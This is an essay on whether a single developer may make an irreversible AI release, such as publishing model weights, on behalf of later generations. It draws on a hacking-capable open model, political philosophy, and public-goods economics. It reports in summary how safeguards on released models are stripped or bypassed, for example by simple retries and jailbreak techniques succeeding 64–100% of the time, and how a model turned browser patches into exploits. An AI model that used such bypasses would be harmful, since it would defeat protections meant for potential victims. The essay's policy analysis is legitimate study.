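# May one actor make an irreversible AI release on behalf of all later generations?

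## What an irreversible AI release is, and who decides on it today

An irreversible AI release makes an AI model or method available in a way that no one can undo. The releaser, who makes that decision, is usually a company but sometimes a university laboratory or a single researcher. Such releases are routine, and most of the models are too weak to matter much to anyone later. But when a model can do something dangerous, everyone born after the release also has to live with the result, which raises the serious question of whether the releaser should have been the one to decide.

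### Weights, servers and lost controls

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. *GLM-5.3*, the download page for a large Chinese model released in August 2026, lists 753 billion of them. The weights can be stored as files on any disk that is big enough, and anyone with the files and the right hardware can run the model.

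A developer can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an app, as with ChatGPT and Claude, or it can publish the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the first kind of model closed and the second open, and defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

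While a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests automatically, ban users, repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way around it, and, as a last resort, switch the model off. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. No one could restrict or suspend access to a model whose weights were already on thousands of private disks. In AISI's view, the developer of an open model permanently loses all of these controls on release.

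A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training gives some weak protection once the weights are released. AISI describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, though its testers rarely needed to reverse it. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some hacking tasks, they just tried again a few times. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering and on training that leaves out harmful material. But a recent preprint found no current approach that withstands every attack, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

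Irrevocability is also part of what users of open models want. The benefits AISI lists include private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, and a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A company that builds a product on open weights relies on nobody being able to take them back, so it is hard to see how a developer could offer that assurance and also keep the power to recall them.

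Publishing weights is the most obvious way to make an irreversible release, but there are two others. One is to publish a method. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its developer attributes every gain to post-training, which is further training of an already trained model. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a sufficiently detailed account of the post-training would have let other people reproduce much of the improvement. They would have needed skill and a lot of computing power, so a published method spreads more slowly than published weights, but it is no easier to retract.

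The other route to an irreversible release is a leak. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days somebody posted them on a public forum. A leak leaves the developer with as little control as publication would, but whoever takes or passes on the files makes the decision to release them. The developer decides only to build the model and how well to guard it.

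"Irreversible" here refers to the model's availability. Nobody can establish that the last private copy is gone, so for practical purposes the model stays available for good. Its capabilities may still matter less as defences improve. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in today's software is less useful to an attacker once maintainers have fixed those flaws and users have installed the fixes. How much this helps depends on whether someone does the work and whether the danger is one that defences can reduce.

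### What "binding later generations" could mean

A decision can bind later people by ordering them to do something. People attempt this when they write a clause into a constitution and forbid any future amendment of it. An AI release gives no orders, so nobody born in 2060 will have a duty to run GLM-5.3, and a parliament of that year will be free to make running it a crime.

A release can also remove an option. Until a model is released, people can keep its capability from everyone outside the developer, or at least try to. If it has been released, a parliament in 2060 can punish its use, but the copies will still exist and the ban will work only as well as its enforcement. The release also gives each later person the option of running the model, but it takes away an option they could only have had together, which is that no one runs it. How much a particular releaser takes away depends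 on how long that option would otherwise have lasted, which may not be long if a rival was about to publish something similar.

A decision can also impose a risk or a cost, and how much it imposes depends on the model. A small translation program imposes almost nothing on anyone. For models with dangerous capabilities, including highly capable hacking models, AISI concludes that open release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That risk leads to costs. If a release gives attackers better tools, a hospital has to either pay for more security or accept the danger. It can fairly complain that somebody else's release has left it with worse choices, but nobody has ordered it to spend the money.

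A release removes an option from later generations and often imposes a risk on them, but it never orders them to do anything. Much of the writing on whether one generation may bind the next concerns constitutions and entrenched laws, which do give orders, so arguments on either side that draw on it need some adjustment before they apply to AI releases.

### The release of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's own test results that day. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, find security flaws and confirm that they are real. Z.ai gave a score of 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%.

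Z.ai seems to have been surprised by its model's abilities, writing on its download page that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. But it had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer may aim for a capability and still get more of it than planned, and it then has to decide whether to release a model it has had little time to understand.

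Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks while it gave the model to selected security partners, tested it, and strengthened its safeguards, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay was a precaution, but screening, monitoring and user verification are safeguards that work on a developer's own servers. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

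Z.ai justified going ahead by arguing on X that a world whose software is open to attack must also have "an open shield". In its view, small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need the best defensive tools too, and a few closed providers should not decide who gets them. Z.ai had some evidence for its argument. It reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers. In July, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had also used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, after the guardrails on American closed models blocked its questions about the incident.

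At the end of the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. By early September, the download page showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. That figure counts requests, so it overstates the number of people, but the page also listed 37 quantized versions (compressed copies that need less hardware) and three that people had retrained for their own purposes. If Z.ai had changed its mind then, it could have taken down little beyond its own page.

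The published outside assessments came after this. On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that can build complete attacks on software without human help and that came "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time; the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders can benefit too.

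Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so its findings about GLM-5.3 are worth checking against other sources. The US government's finding and October tests by the security firm Irregular give some support on capability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. It never completed the other 10, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it roughly half a year behind the closed models. The exact percentages on the weakness of the safeguards come from Anthropic's own testing, though the general finding fits AISI's experience with earlier open models.

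### Huang, Amodei and the developer's choice

Anthropic's report came out during an argument that had begun in July. Moonshot, another Chinese company, had announced a strong open model, Kimi K3, and American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter defending open weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was not among them but signed within days. According to the letter, open systems help "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available" (quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

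Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they published the weights. But he held that open models are harder to guard and monitor, and he wanted mandatory safety testing for all models, open and closed, before release. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, reported that he also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

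The quarrel had widened by autumn. In September Huang told CBS News that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", and soon afterwards he pressed Amodei about his warnings at the White House. Their exchange was about AI risk in general. *Media Monitor* (2026), a second Newsroom America digest of *MIT Technology Review*, presents the GLM-5.3 report as the latest round and notes the substantial commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to a closed model.

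Huang and Amodei disagree mostly about whether openness does more good than harm. They differ more narrowly on who should decide. Huang led a letter asking Washington to avoid curbs, which would leave each release to its developer. Amodei proposed mandatory testing, which would subject releases to a condition the developer had not set.

In this case the developer, Z.ai, decided to publish the weights, how long to wait, which partners could look first, what counted as enough testing and which licence to attach. The Chinese government could presumably have intervened, but neither Reuters nor Axios reports that any official took part in the decision. In the spring, Anthropic had faced the same choice with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of comparable hacking ability. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic also made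 that decision itself, but it could still have changed it the following week.

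## Standing and legitimacy: what is being asked of the releaser

Someone who objects to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 could mean that it broke the law, that it will do more harm than good, that it was morally wrong, or that it was not Z.ai's decision to make. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

If the release was lawful, that may only mean that no legislature has prohibited it yet, since legislatures often take years to write rules for a new technology. Whether the release was beneficial depends on how the flaws that defenders find and fix with the model compare with the attacks it makes possible. Whether it was morally permissible is a separate question, because Z.ai had to act on the evidence it had, and the outcome alone can't show whether it was careful or reckless.

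Suppose the release turns out well and Z.ai had good reason to expect this. A hospital administrator who had to pay for extra security could accept both points and still ask why a company in Beijing was entitled to decide, which is a question of standing. If a man sells his brother's car without asking, he has made a decision that belonged to his brother, even if he gets an excellent price and his brother would have sold it for far too little. Standing affects whether an act is permissible, since it is usually wrong to make other people's decisions for them. But someone without standing may sometimes act in an emergency, such as by breaking down a neighbour's door to put out a fire.

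### Justification and legitimacy

Political philosophers have mostly used states to study the difference between a good arrangement and the right to impose it. A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that many of them have lost sight of this difference. In his usage, to justify the state is to show that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better for people than having no state. Legitimacy is a particular state's exclusive right to impose binding duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not.

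On the view that Simmons takes from John Locke, a state's right to rule a person comes from its actual dealings with that person, above all from the person's free consent. A state may therefore be legitimate for one resident and illegitimate for her neighbour. If an outside power forced a decent, limited state on an unwilling people, that state might be of a justifiable kind and still have no right to rule them.

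Simmons compares the state to a business. A business can be efficient, generous and good to its willing customers without gaining any right to have you as a customer. Z.ai's argument that the world needs "an open shield" is a justification in his sense. It may be a good one, and the people who downloaded the model are willing customers. But the release also affects the hospital, which never agreed to it.

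Popularity would not give the releaser legitimacy either. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, treat a government as legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that a government could then make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating people. Hundreds of thousands of downloads, or an open letter signed by Nvidia and Microsoft, are evidence that many people want open models, but not that anyone has a right to decide for the people who don't.

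Simmons's main opponents are followers of Immanuel Kant, who think that a good enough justification also supplies legitimacy. Kant held that people's rights are secure only under a common system of law, so everyone has a duty to join one and obey it. Simmons replies that even if I ought to live under some state, it does not follow that I owe obedience to the one that happens to claim me. But even if Simmons were wrong, Kant's argument would give a releaser little help. It depends on the state being necessary for anyone to enjoy their rights at all, and it would be implausible to claim the same of an open-weight model.

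### Liberty and power

Simmons describes a right to impose duties, but an AI release imposes none, so a releaser may not need that kind of right. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in the 1910s, distinguished several meanings of "I have a right to do this", and two of them matter here.

One is a liberty. I am at liberty to do something if I have no duty to anyone not to do it. Halpin, a legal theorist at the National University of Singapore, gives the example of a piece of land called Whiteacre. If Y is at liberty to enter it, X has no right that Y stay out. The other is a power, the ability to change somebody's legal position. If X owns Whiteacre, X can sell it, and everyone else then owes the duty to keep out to the new owner. Parliaments exercise powers when they pass taxes.

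Z.ai exercised a small legal power when it attached the MIT licence, giving up most of whatever right it had to stop people from copying and altering the files. But it relied only on a liberty towards the hospital and later generations. In effect, it claimed that it owed them no duty to hold back.

A liberty is easier to establish than a power because it requires no mandate. Simmons notes that some theorists understand even a state's legitimacy as a mere liberty to coerce, which gives nobody a duty to obey. On that reading, a justified state is much closer to being legitimate, and a releaser might similarly argue that it needs only a good case for releasing.

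If later people have a claim on the living not to be exposed to serious danger without good reason, the releaser is not at liberty to make a release that exposes them to such danger. A bare liberty also gives no protection from interference. If Y is merely at liberty to enter Whiteacre, X may do nothing wrong by locking the gate first. Similarly, a government that blocked a release would wrong the developer only if the developer also had a right against interference, such as a freedom to publish.

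So the better question is whether anyone has a claim against Z.ai making this choice alone. Asking who authorised Z.ai to rule over later generations is a mistake, because it does not rule over them.

### Does knowing more give a laboratory authority?

A laboratory might say that it should decide because it understands its model better than anyone else. The best-known argument from superior judgment to authority is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second is "more likely to act successfully for the reasons which apply to him" (quoted in Simmons) if he follows the first person's instructions than if he works things out alone. These are reasons he has before he receives any instructions.

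For example, a hospital's technical staff have a reason to protect patients' records. If a laboratory that has just found a flaw tells them to install a fix tonight, they will probably protect the records better by installing it than by spending a month studying the flaw themselves. The laboratory therefore passes Raz's test on this matter. It has authority only where its judgment is better than the hospital's, so it might have none over a hospital with an excellent security team.

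The test applies only to instructions, and a release is not one, but we can adapt it by asking whether people would do better, by their own reasons, if they left the release decision to the laboratory. The laboratory has the advantage of having trained the model and seen the test results. But the decision also depends on how quickly hospitals install fixes and on what criminals will do, and a developer has no special knowledge of either. Even its knowledge of its own model may be incomplete, as Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3's hacking ability showed. Anthropic has the same kind of expertise and judged the release dangerous, so people who wanted to defer to experts would first have to choose between two companies that both have money at stake.

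More research could reduce the factual disagreement, but a laboratory could not learn from it how much danger other people should accept in exchange for cheaper tools or for independence from a few large suppliers. People who agree on every fact can still weigh the danger and the benefits differently. A patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows far more about it. Raz allowed for cases like this, in which it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well.

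A laboratory that acts for later generations is guessing about their values as well as about facts. According to a 2024 blog essay from Edinburgh University Press, writing on relations between generations concentrates on justice and neglects legitimacy, and although some needs of future people are easy to predict, "we have no idea what they will think about what we do today". A laboratory can safely assume that people in 2060 will want working hospitals, but it cannot know how much risk to those hospitals they would have accepted for the sake of open software.

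This ignorance weakens the claim that the laboratory's expertise entitles it to decide. But that ignorance does not show that some other body should decide instead, because everyone else alive today shares it, including every parliament.

### The objection that a releaser commands no one

The most serious objection to this inquiry is that a releaser doesn't need legitimacy. Philosophers ask for it from rulers because rulers give orders and punish people who disobey, and a releaser does neither. If I open a restaurant and put yours out of business, I have affected you badly, but nobody thinks I needed your vote to open it.

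*Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries 2021) offers the basis for a careful version of this objection, though its subject is law. Gosseries treats ruling people as only one way of affecting them, and takes it to require both making a rule and enforcing it. A state can forbid its citizens to do something abroad because it can punish them when they return or seize a house they left behind. A generation can do neither to people born after its members have died. Gosseries concludes that we leave rules to later people without ruling them, since they can repeal the rules or choose not to enforce them. If even a constitution does not rule later generations, a released file of model weights certainly doesn't.

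Other philosophers think that the dead can rule. In *Intergenerational Subjection*, Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead do so through intermediaries, when they meant to guide later people's behaviour and later officials treat their rules as binding and can enforce them. This would cover an old constitution that judges still apply, but not GLM-5.3, which contains no rules for anyone to apply. The designer of the QWERTY keyboard has constrained typists since the 1870s without ordering them to do anything, and Z.ai's position is much closer to his than to that of the framers of a constitution.

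So the objection succeeds against one version of the demand, since a releaser does not need the kind of legitimacy that a government needs. But Gosseries himself stresses that people who have no right to a vote may still have strong claims of justice. In his example, a country that builds a power plant may owe neighbouring countries a great deal, even if they need not take part in the decision.

### Domination without commands

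Republican political philosophers argue that who decides matters even when nobody gives an order. They hold that you dominate me if you can interfere in my life as you please, whether or not you ever do. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may go years without giving a harsh order. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill throughout.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) distinguishes "vertical" domination, by the state, from "horizontal" domination, by fellow citizens. A private company could be guilty of the horizontal kind.

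*Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations* (Ojanen, 2019) sets out the philosopher John Nolt's 2011 argument that the living dominate later generations through their greenhouse gas emissions. Nolt borrowed three conditions for domination from another republican theorist, Frank Lovett: one side has much more power, the other cannot leave the relationship, and no rules limit how the stronger side uses its power. He added a fourth, that the domination does harm. He argued that the living meet all four. Their emissions change the climate for later people, who can neither retaliate nor choose when they are born. No common law governs what the living may do to them, and droughts, floods and famines are likely to follow.

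Nolt also listed features that make this domination especially unjust. A minority dominates a majority, which he put very roughly at 100 billion people or more. The victims are innocent and have no voice, the motives are often frivolous, and the damage gets worse with time. Kristin Shrader-Frechette reviewed *The Ethics of Global Climate Change*, the book that contains Nolt's chapter, and cited its conclusion as an example of belabouring the obvious.

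An AI release fits the first three conditions about as well as emissions do. Whether it meets the harm condition depends on the model, and the evidence on GLM-5.3 is still disputed. Some of the aggravating features are missing, since giving defenders better tools is not a frivolous motive and the danger from a hacking model may shrink over time rather than grow.

But the conclusion that Shrader-Frechette found obvious may be false. In *Power and future people's freedom*, Ludvig Beckman (2016) argues that emissions do not dominate anyone, because being hurt by what earlier people did is different from being subject to their capacity to interfere. As Ojanen explains it, a master can interfere at any moment of a slave's life, while the dead can do nothing more to the living. Domination also involves intentional control, and climate change is a side effect of people going about their lives. Beckman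 does think constitutions can dominate later people under certain conditions, which leads him to the awkward conclusion that entrenching a clause to protect them from climate change is more likely to add to their domination than to prevent it.

Beckman's point about continuing control is an even stronger reason not to treat a release as domination, because publishing the weights ends the developer's control. A company like Anthropic, which can still suspend access to its models, fits his idea of a dominator better. But Z.ai published its model deliberately, unlike the billions of people who warm the climate without ever having decided to.

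Ojanen answers Beckman by widening the idea of domination. He argues that if I can fix the conditions in which you will live, I have power over you, even if I have finished using it before you are born. Corey Katz argues in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* that we can speak coherently of dominating posterity only if we change the definitions that Pettit and Lovett use. That seems right, and "domination" may no longer be the best word after the change.

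The complaint does not depend on the word, though. Later people have to live with a choice that one party made as it pleased, without answering to anyone who might have spoken for them. Ojanen accepts that the living will always have more power than the unborn, but claims that they need not use it arbitrarily, because institutions can restrict what they do with it. This implies that a releaser should not be the only judge of whether its own release is acceptable, which is a much more modest requirement than a mandate to govern. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed would be a limited check of this sort. Giving later people some form of democratic representation would go much further.

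### The printing press and synthetic fertiliser

Any such demand must be tested against the history of invention. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz in the mid-fifteenth century. The press spread learning across Europe, but also religious hatred and manuals for hunting witches. In the early twentieth century, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch worked out how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser made from it now supports roughly half the world's population. The same process supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War, and fertiliser runoff has killed much of the life in some coastal waters. None of these men asked later generations for permission, and it would be absurd to say they should have waited for it.

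Ojanen answers a general form of this objection by arguing that earlier generations had less power over the future and did their limited harm unknowingly. This is fair for most of history but not for fertiliser. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes publicly urged his colleagues to find a way to fix nitrogen, because he expected the world to run short of wheat. Chemists knew that success would change how humanity fed itself.

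A more promising approach is to limit the demand to certain decisions. In *What's wrong with the presentist bias?*, Anja Karnein argues that democracies should include future generations only on the narrow set of issues where they risk being dominated. Ojanen, in *Technological Progress and Intergenerational Domination*, finds this too narrow. He worries that predictive algorithms will carry today's discrimination into the future, and he thinks the structural problem extends beyond particular technologies. But someone who wants to question a few AI releases without also condemning the printing press needs a limit like Karnein's. It might be based on four features: the scale of the effects, their irreversibility, the inability of those affected to opt out, and serious disagreement about the risk when the decision is made.

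Irreversibility distinguishes the release of GLM-5.3's weights from printing and fertiliser better than scale does, since few things have changed more lives than fertiliser. One decision put the weights beyond recall within days. Nobody could have made Europe forget how to print, but each new press needed a workshop, metal type and skilled workers, and a ruler could close it. An ammonia plant is larger still and easier to shut. The world came to depend on fertiliser through decades of separate decisions by governments, companies and farmers, and people could watch the results along the way.

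Whole countries could opt out of an earlier technology, though they lost its benefits. The first press to print books in Ottoman Turkish opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, but harvests fell and it abandoned the ban within the year. Individuals often had less choice, like the fishermen whose waters were ruined by fertiliser run-off. A country can decline to use GLM-5.3, but that does not stop someone abroad from using it to attack the country's hospitals.

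Disagreement about risk also separates the cases fairly well. Some scholars disliked printing, and Crookes spoke for informed people who wanted more nitrogen, but well-informed people were already arguing about the dangers of open models with strong hacking skills when Z.ai published its weights. Disagreement is an imperfect guide, because a competitor can manufacture it and an anxious public can disagree about anything. It also misses dangers that no one suspects. Manufacturers sold CFCs as refrigerants from about 1930, and scientists did not discover the threat to the ozone layer until the 1970s. It would be harsh to say that the inventors of CFCs lacked standing to sell them, because they had no reason to think they were risking anything that belonged to other people.

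Most AI releases do not have all four features. A small translation model, for example, cannot be recalled, but no informed person thinks it dangerous. GLM-5.3 has all four to some degree, and a model that gave real help to someone making a biological weapon would have them to a much higher degree. The features also apply outside AI, for instance to the release of an engineered organism that spreads through a wild species. This counts in their favour, because a test that applied only to AI would look like prejudice against AI.

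The four features may still cover too many releases. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad, and nobody could recall it. Officials feared it would hide criminals and spies, whose victims would have had no way to opt out. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996, and many people now think he did the world a service. One could exclude PGP by adding a threshold for the worst plausible harm, but a threshold that high would probably exclude GLM-5.3 too. It seems better to use the four features to identify when a releaser owes others an account of why it should be the one to decide. Zimmermann had a good account, because the obvious alternative was to leave the decision to the governments whose surveillance his program was meant to prevent.

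## The most permissive actor, and the excuse that someone else would do it

Z.ai did not need anyone's agreement to publish GLM-5.3, and the companies that would have kept such a model closed could not stop it. People who fear dangerous releases conclude from this that the least cautious company decides for everyone. A company that makes such a release can use the same fact to argue that it changed nothing, because another company would soon have done the same.

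### One release is enough

Suppose several laboratories can each build a certain model, and any one of them can publish it irreversibly. Whether the world gets the model then depends only on the laboratory most willing to publish, not on the majority or average view.

Suppose five laboratories, A to E, can all build the same model and agree that publishing it carries a 10% risk of a serious disaster. They disagree only about how much risk the benefits of openness would justify. A would accept 1%, B 2%, C 3%, D 5% and E 20%. Four of the five would withhold the model, and so would a laboratory with the average tolerance of 6.2%, but E publishes it. Even if A became ten times as cautious, E would still publish. Adding a sixth laboratory could not prevent this, and if it accepted more than 20%, even riskier models could be published. Real laboratories also misjudge risks, which creates another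 problem, the unilateralist's curse.

Economists have studied this pattern in public goods, which benefit everyone once somebody provides them. They had usually assumed that the total is the sum of individual contributions, but Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described other cases. In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the total. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In a best-shot case, the largest contribution sets the total, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses the term "single best effort" for cases like deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for the whole world.

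A release is a best-shot case for people who want a model published, since one publisher is enough, and a weakest-link case for people who want it withheld, since their effort fails as soon as one laboratory publishes. In theory, people should free-ride least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot cases, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this by experiment. That sounds encouraging for withholding, because a laboratory that wants the model withheld knows that publishing it would ruin everybody's effort.

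But laboratory E doesn't value withholding, and it may have much to gain from publishing. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which would spread it much further. A company in that position might accept a risk from publishing that it would otherwise refuse.

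The closest match to an AI release in this literature is the geoengineering model in Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Aircraft could cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Weitzman cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized country could afford alone. In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. If any country can add particles and none can remove them, the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount, and the others get more than they want. Weitzman calls this country the "dominant free driver", in contrast to a free rider, who lets others pay.

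Weitzman's result depends on the assumption that countries can't undo what others have done. If every country could freely do so, his model would have no settled outcome. An AI release fits this assumption better than geoengineering does, because the particles used in geoengineering fall out of the stratosphere within a few years and somebody has to keep replacing them.

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the amount of cooling, with votes proportional to population. Raising the amount would take three quarters of the votes, while lowering it would take only one quarter. He chose these fractions by assuming that each unit of too much cooling does three times as much harm as a unit of too little. He proved that, under this assumption, the winning amount also minimizes total harm.

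We can apply the same calculation to the five laboratories. Each laboratory loses three points for every percentage point of risk the rule allows above the level that laboratory would accept, and one point for every percentage point below it.

| Who must agree before anyone publishes | Highest risk allowed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 20% | 207 |
| Three of the five | 3% | 28 |
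| Four of the five | 2% | 25 |
| All five | 1% | 26 |

Leaving the decision to any one laboratory is by far the worst rule here, even though it gives E exactly what E wants. The choice among the other three matters much less. Weitzman calls his own proposal naive and admits he has no strong foundation for giving everyone the same three-to-one ratio. The proposal would also lose half its value for open weights, because no vote could lower the amount afterwards. The table counts only the laboratories' losses, not those of hospitals or people not yet born.

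### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage with plausible text. The company worried people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It then released two intermediate versions, in May and August, while it watched for misuse. OpenAI said from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so.

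Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the largest model and was going to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which had cost about $50,000 in computing. They called their announcement "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". OpenAI published its own largest version in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

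This is what we would expect from the five-laboratory example. Several groups could have published, most held back, and one release made the others' restraint irrelevant. But OpenAI's caution delayed the largest model by six months, and Leahy's decision shows that a conversation can change how willing someone is to publish. The permissive actors also seem to have done little harm, so an actor can disagree with most of its peers without being wrong.

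Two students could not afford to copy a leading model from scratch today. The permissive actors are now companies, and several groups have measured how far they trail the developers of closed models. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026, so anyone could then download a rough equal of the best closed model on sale at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

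The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of an average of four months for general ability in the first part of the year. In July, AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One AISI test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

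These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter figures may understate how far open models lag. All the comparisons also start from the date a closed model went on sale. As Raschka notes, its developer may have had the ability earlier, and could have published it then.

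Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. So it has been fairly safe to predict that somebody will publish a model that matches today's best closed ones in general ability, but less safe to predict the same for every dangerous ability. AISI warned that its results could not show whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026.

### Time, governments and rivals

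The most willing laboratory decides the outcome only once it can build the model. If A can build it now and E needs another eight months, A's choice decides the outcome for those eight months. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

How much the extra time helps depends on how defenders use it. In October, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's maintainers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it reaches users. An extra three months may protect a hospital that installs updates promptly but do almost nothing for one that doesn't.

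Governments can also restrain laboratories, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. Later that summer, Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A government has much less power over foreign laboratories, so the most permissive state may matter as much as the most permissive company.

Each laboratory's tolerance is also fixed in the five-laboratory example, but in practice it may depend on what the others are likely to do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI system at once, or test it first and deploy later. Either system may prove unsafe. A firm that deploys a safe system early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. The two systems probably share some faults because they rely on similar technology, so each firm can learn from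 what happens to the other.

Suppose two firms' AI systems have the same faults and a 55% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal any problem. In each period, a firm with the market to itself earns 1 from a safe system and loses 1 from an unsafe one, and two firms split the gain or loss. An early entrant with a safe system keeps 70% of the market. Under the formulas that Choi and colleagues derive, each firm expects a profit of 0.225 if both wait. A firm that rushed ahead alone would expect 0.215, so neither has a reason to go first. But a firm that expects the other to rush would expect 0.175 from rushing too and 0.135 from waiting. Both may therefore rush, although each would expect more if both waited. If the early entrant kept 75% of the market, each would rush whatever it expected the other to do.

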